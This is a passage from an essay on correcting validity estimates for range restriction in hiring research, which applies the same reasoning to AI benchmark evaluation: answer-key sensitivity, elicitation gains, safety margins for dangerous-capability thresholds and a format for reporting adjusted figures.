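Oh and colleagues criticized the revision for "dichotomous thinking" because it seemed to rule out corrections in every concurrent study. Sackett and colleagues answered that they distinguish only between analysts who have the necessary information and those who don't. That information can be the ratio of the two standard deviations for the test itself, or the same ratio for the measure the employer actually hired on plus that measure's correlation with the test. An analyst who has either should correct, whatever the study's design.

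They drew their procedure as a decision tree, and their written advice comes to roughly this:

1. Separate the studies in which the employer used the test to hire from those in which it did not. Never apply one correction to both groups.
2. Where the employer used the test, look for the standard deviations among applicants and among the people hired. If both are credible, correct with the formula that fits the way the employer hired.
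3. Where the employer did not use the test, ask whether it hired on a close substitute. A firm that changes test vendors and tries the new test on its existing staff may have a narrow range of scores even though the study is concurrent.
4. If nobody measured the applicants, examine any stand-in for their standard deviation. Norms for the same occupation may do. General population norms and overall hiring rates usually won't, and an invented value never will.
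5. If no credible value remains, make no correction and tell the reader that the figure is probably low.
6. Average the groups, weighting each by its number of people.

Sackett and colleagues also suggested a cheap way to get the missing information. When a firm tests its current workers, it can give the same test to current applicants without using their scores to hire. The firm then has both standard deviations and no longer needs a borrowed value.

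One piece of their advice seems to be a slip. They tell analysts who must borrow from a range of U ratios to consider a value near the high end, as a conservative choice. But a high U gives a large correction, so a high value is conservative only for the inverse ratio, u.

### How large is the error either way?

Suppose a correction multiplies the observed result by some factor, and the only published factor is 1.5. This factor differs from U because it applies to the result itself. The table compares the errors from making no correction, borrowing the 1.5, and guessing a modest 1.15.

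| True factor | No correction | Borrowed factor of 1.5 | Guess of 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 7% too low | 39% too high | 6% too high |
| 1.25 | 20% too low | 20% too high | 8% too low |
| 1.40 | 29% too low | 7% too high | 18% too low |

Making no correction is more accurate than applying the borrowed factor of 1.5 only if the true factor is below 1.25, halfway between 1 and 1.5. An analyst therefore needs some evidence that the true correction is small before relying on the principle of conservative estimation.

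For ability tests in jobs of medium complexity, the choice was between an uncorrected .36 and Hunter's .51. The uncorrected figure is closer if the true validity is below about .44, which corresponds to a U of about 1.25. If the adjusted estimate of .41 from the older battery studies is right, Hunter's figure is off by .10 and the uncorrected one by .05. If the unadjusted estimate of .45 is right, Hunter's figure is slightly closer.

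The guess of 1.15 beats no correction in every row. Leaving out a correction is also a guess that the factor is exactly 1, the lowest it could be if hiring narrowed the scores at all. But Sackett and colleagues had a good reason to forbid guesses, because an analyst who may choose 1.15 without evidence may also choose 1.5. The meta-analyses of job knowledge tests and interviews had done something very similar.

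The drawback of the rule is that readers will take the uncorrected figure for a central estimate unless someone tells them it is a lower limit with respect to range restriction. Sackett's team warned them, but also described the revised figures, many of them uncorrected, as its best estimates.

### Reporting a range

An analyst who can't defend any single correction can show the results of several. Sackett and colleagues did this for ability tests. They varied the correlation between the test and the employer's basis for hiring from .10 to .90, and the share of applicants hired from 90 percent to 1 percent. The validity estimate ranged from .31 to .50, but never rose above .34 when the correlation was .50 or less. Readers who disagree about how employers hired can use these results to see how much their disagreement affects the estimate.

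This is a sensitivity analysis, which changes an assumption and records how far the result moves. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of the defensible choices, and the table is a small example. It starts from the average observed validity of .24 in the studies behind the revised estimate and applies the direct formula. Analysts have used or recommended each of the four reliabilities for studies of ability tests. The values of U run from no restriction to Hunter's figure.

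| Reliability of ratings | U = 1.00 | U = 1.06 | U = 1.16 | U = 1.30 | U = 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | .27 | .28 | .31 | .34 | .39 |
| .70 | .29 | .30 | .33 | .36 | .41 |
| .60 | .31 | .33 | .35 | .39 | .44 |
| .52 | .33 | .35 | .38 | .42 | .47 |

None of the 20 results in the table reaches .51, although that figure was for medium-complexity jobs, where the raw correlations were higher. The reliability of the ratings matters about as much as U, the subject of the more famous dispute. With a reliability of .60, raising U from 1.00 to 1.30 adds .08. With a U of 1.16, lowering the reliability from .80 to .52 adds .07.

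The average of the 20 results has no special meaning, because adding another row of low reliabilities would raise it. An analyst should also leave out values that the evidence has made implausible. Without the column for Hunter's U, which is hard to reconcile with how employers hired, the highest result is .42. No table of this kind can reveal an error that affects every cell, such as supervisors overlooking part of the job.

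AI evaluators can do the same with the choices behind a benchmark score, as METR did for its time horizons. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) kept a system's output fixed and changed the answer key. Their benchmark tests whether systems can find personal information in text in six languages. They had labels from two independent annotators, the published key that combined those labels, and an expert review of a sample. The score combines the share of flagged items that were right with the share of real items the system found. Changing the key moved one output's score by 4.95 points and another's by 2.00. The largest change in a single language was 7.55 points.

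Both outputs were scored against the same answer keys, but the gap between them moved by 2.95 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.97 to 3.87. A lead of 2 points on this benchmark could therefore depend on whose labels the evaluator used. Kulshreshtha and colleagues want evaluators to report this band beside the score, and anyone who has kept the original annotations can calculate it.

Sometimes such a check is reassuring. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026), a second grader, GPT-4.1, regraded the work of 20 models, including its own. The two rankings had a correlation of .981, and no model moved more than two places. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on which of the two graders is used, but weaker evidence that the scores themselves are accurate, since both graders might be too lenient.

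### Borrowed elicitation gains

The AI correction closest in purpose to Hunter's adjusts for weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance, so an evaluator who tests a model with basic tools will expect the score to be too low. Suppose the model completes 40 percent of the tasks. If better elicitation multiplied older models' scores by 1.5, the evaluator might report 60 percent. But if it would multiply the new model's score by only 1.1, the figure should be 44 percent.

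Multiplying a success rate can also give an impossible answer, since 70 percent times 1.5 is 105 percent. Going from 40 to 60 percent multiplies the odds of success by 2.25. The same change in odds would raise a score of 70 percent to 84 percent, while adding 20 points would raise it to 90 percent. All three rules give the same answer for the older model, so we can't tell from its results which one to apply to a stronger model.

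Elicitation gains vary by model and task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In their main experiment, they ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks, and they added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. They gave each run between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. They also had models summarize their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit up to 999 answers.

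The larger budgets substantially improved scores on the cybersecurity tests, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, a test of work on a computer's command line. Gains on other benchmarks were weaker. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. An evaluator who borrows an elicitation gain measured on older models could therefore correct a new model's score by too little, the opposite of Hunter's error.

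The kind of help also mattered. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark in the main experiment. Telling the model whether its answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but users can realistically do this only if they can check answers, as a hacker can by trying to break in. The size of the FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the experiment used only 12 of its problems.

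Differences in elicitation can affect performance more than differences between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR result showing this for certain agent tasks. The models METR tested are long out of date, but the result suggests that comparing a carefully prompted model with one tested on its default settings can be misleading.

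A model's measured safety may also change when developers put it inside other software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared direct questioning with a setup that splits a task into parts and combines the answers. Across 23 pairs of model and benchmark, the change in score correlated at −.41 with the original score, so a single adjustment would not have fitted them all. The evidence is thin, because the result barely reached statistical significance and noise alone tends to produce a negative correlation: a score that was high by luck will usually fall on a second measurement.

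AI evaluators can usually improve the elicitation of the model they are testing, though this takes some computing and staff time. Running even 50 of the tasks with and without the improved elicitation would give an estimate of the gain for that model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, warns that default settings may hide an ability and that prompts tuned too closely to the test may exaggerate it. Evaluators can guard against exaggeration by tuning the prompts on one set of tasks and measuring the gain on another.

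### Safety margins

Evaluators cannot measure some gains in advance. Attackers may fine-tune a stolen or openly released model in ways evaluators did not try, and someone may later invent a better method. Developers can allow for such gains with a safety margin, by acting before a test result reaches the level they consider dangerous.

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if attackers could get it to complete 60 percent of a set of harmful tasks. If attackers could get 1.5 times the evaluator's score, the developer should act when that score reaches 40 percent. If they could get only 1.1 times the score, the developer could wait until about 55 percent. This margin applies the elicitation correction to the threshold instead of the score, so it is no more reliable than the factor used to calculate it.

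Developers may state the aim of such a margin without giving the numbers needed to calculate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that elicitation effort should be extrapolated to the resources of the attackers the developer has in mind. The reviewers gave the rule 75 percent on their scale and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed attackers would have and how much compute it had used for fine-tuning.

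McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of computing budgets instead of at a single one, which can replace part of the guesswork. Results at the largest budgets indicate what a well-funded group could achieve, and results at the smallest indicate what people with little money could. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit under that setup, and the developer needs a wider margin.

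### Which error is the cautious one?

A low estimate is cautious when the claim is that a model can do useful work, because a company that relies on the model suffers if its real ability is lower. A high estimate is cautious when the claim is that a model can't do something dangerous. Suppose both claims depend on whether the model can complete half of some set of tasks, and the defensible range is 44 to 60 percent. Because that range includes 50 percent, a buyer can't count on the model to complete half the tasks and a developer can't rule it out. Reporting only the "conservative" 44 percent would serve the buyer well but falsely reassure the developer.

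The direction reverses again for a measure such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, where the lower estimate is the cautious one. The same reasoning applies to upper limits on failure rates.

Erring on the side of overestimating danger at every step also does harm. If an evaluator multiplies three adjustments that are each 20 percent too high, the final figure is 73 percent too high. Developers would then hold back harmless models, and people might stop taking evaluators' warnings seriously.

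Ones and Viswesvaran's demand for unbiased estimates is useful here, because an evaluator can estimate the ability as accurately as possible and leave caution to the decision rule. If releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold back whenever the probability of danger is above 10 percent. At 10 percent, the expected losses are equal (9 × .10 = 1 × .90). The developer can then debate openly how bad each error would be, without having to guess how much caution is already in the score.

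### A format for reporting

A report of an adjusted figure should let the reader undo each adjustment. The example below is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release a model without extra safeguards against cyberattacks. The developer will add them unless it can rule out a success rate of 50%. |
| Target population | Attacks on similar systems over the next six months by groups with public tools and $10,000 of computing |
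| Raw result | 80 of 200 tasks (40%), with basic tools and one attempt each. The 95% interval is 33–47%. |
| Grading adjustment | None. Engineers checked a random sample of this model's outputs and found no net error. |
| Elicitation adjustment | Between 1.1, measured on this model with 50 of the tasks, and 1.5, borrowed from older models |
| Range | 44–60% from the elicitation adjustment alone, and about 37–70% if the ends of the raw interval are used too |
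| Conclusion | The test does not rule out 50%. Add the safeguards, or repeat the test with better elicitation. |

The entry for elicitation shows that the top of the range depends on other models, so a developer who thinks 60 percent is too pessimistic knows what to measure next.

Much of this format matches current guidance. The International Network tells evaluators to settle the purpose of an evaluation before running it, define what they are measuring, and refer to the purpose in their report. If they refine a test during an evaluation, it asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also tells them to compare automatic grading with human judgments on a representative sample. The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence of external validity, meaning that results hold outside the test. An evaluator can't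 show this without naming a target population.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced draft practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and sought comments on them until March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announces a companion report, warns that common analyses can rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance, or misstate uncertainty. An evaluator can address all three problems by listing the adjustments and the range and stating which kind of performance the figure describes.

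The international guidance is narrower than the format in that it leaves out the interpretation of results, along with tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave. An evaluator who follows it completely must still work out which end of the range matters for the decision.
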